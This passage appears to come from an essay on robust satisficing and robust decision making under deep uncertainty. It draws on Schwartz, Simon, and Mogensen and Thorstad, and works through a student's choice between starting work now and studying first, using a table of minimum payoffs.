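Schwartz and colleagues apply a related rule, which they call *robust satisficing*, to choosing a college. They suggest asking what would be good enough, and then which college would provide it under the widest range of possible futures. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores and add them up, but a seventeen-year-old doesn't know whether she will get along with her roommate, whether the best biology professor will leave, or whether she will still care about biology. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's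 word for accepting an adequate option. Simon was mainly concerned with people's limited ability to process information, whereas Schwartz and colleagues recommend satisficing because the information needed to maximise isn't available.

In the two-by-two example, the student could choose a minimum expected payoff and see which chances of early arrival each option can tolerate.

| Minimum expected payoff | Start now is good enough if early arrival is | Study first is good enough if early arrival is |
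|---|---|---|
| 2 | at any probability | at most 96% likely |
| 3 | at least 33% likely | at most 94% likely |
| 4 | at least 67% likely | at most 92% likely |
| 10 | never | at most 80% likely |

With a minimum of 2, starting now is the more robust option because it always meets that minimum, but studying first meets a minimum of 3 over a wider range. The more robust option changes at a minimum of about 2.1, so a student who hasn't thought hard about the difference between 2 and 3 won't be able to defend her answer.

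One advantage of a fixed minimum over regret is that adding the emergency project can't change how studying and starting now compare, because the project doesn't affect whether either is worth at least 3. This is why Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed minimum to RAND's usual practice of measuring regret.

They also see an advantage in using a minimum rather than counting how often each option is best. Across all probabilities from 0 to 100%, studying first is best over 91% of the range and starting now over 9.4%. But if the student listed ten slightly different master's programmes that split the 91% equally, each would be best over only about 9.1%. Starting now would then come first, although the choice between work and study had not changed. A minimum avoids this because several similar programmes can all pass.

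However, comparing the widths of ranges may still rely on probabilities. Saying that a range of 94 percentage points beats one of 67 treats every point as equally important, which is very close to treating every point as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think a defender of the rule can resist this objection if no single probability is the true one, but they aren't sure the reply will persuade people. The answer also depends on where the range stops. If the student considers only her range of 50% to 95% and sets the minimum at 3, starting now meets the minimum throughout and studying first falls short at the very top, so the answer reverses again.

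A rule that accepts any "good enough" option can also accept one that is plainly worse than another. If two programmes both pass and one is better in every scenario, she has no reason to choose the other. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the minimum to rule options out, then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

That is probably the most sensible way for one person to use the rule. The student can set minimums for things she would not trade away, such as paying the rent, keeping her visa and staying well. She can drop any option that fails one of them in a scenario she takes seriously, then compare the expected values of the rest using her best guess about the date. She knows what her rent is, so these minimums are easier to set than a minimum number of "units of impact".

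A minimum for impact is much harder to justify. Lempert and colleagues say that robustness suits people who want to avoid bad outcomes as well as seize opportunities, and that an entrepreneur willing to risk a great deal for great wealth may need a different rule. Someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI may be in a similar position. If 50 units really would do ten times as much good as 5, she gives up most of the good she could have done if she settles for 5.

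Schwartz and Schuldenfrei, in *What It Takes to Make Good Decisions*, go further and reject rational choice theory as a standard for personal decisions, because putting a decision into numbers leaves out much of the person and the situation. This objection applies to a worst-case payoff of 3 units as much as to a payoff of 50.

The student also cannot choose a rule by its results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet know whether robust decision making leads to better decisions, because the method is too new and the decisions it informs take too long to show their results. They judge it by whether its principles seem reasonable, and the student will have to judge rules the same way.
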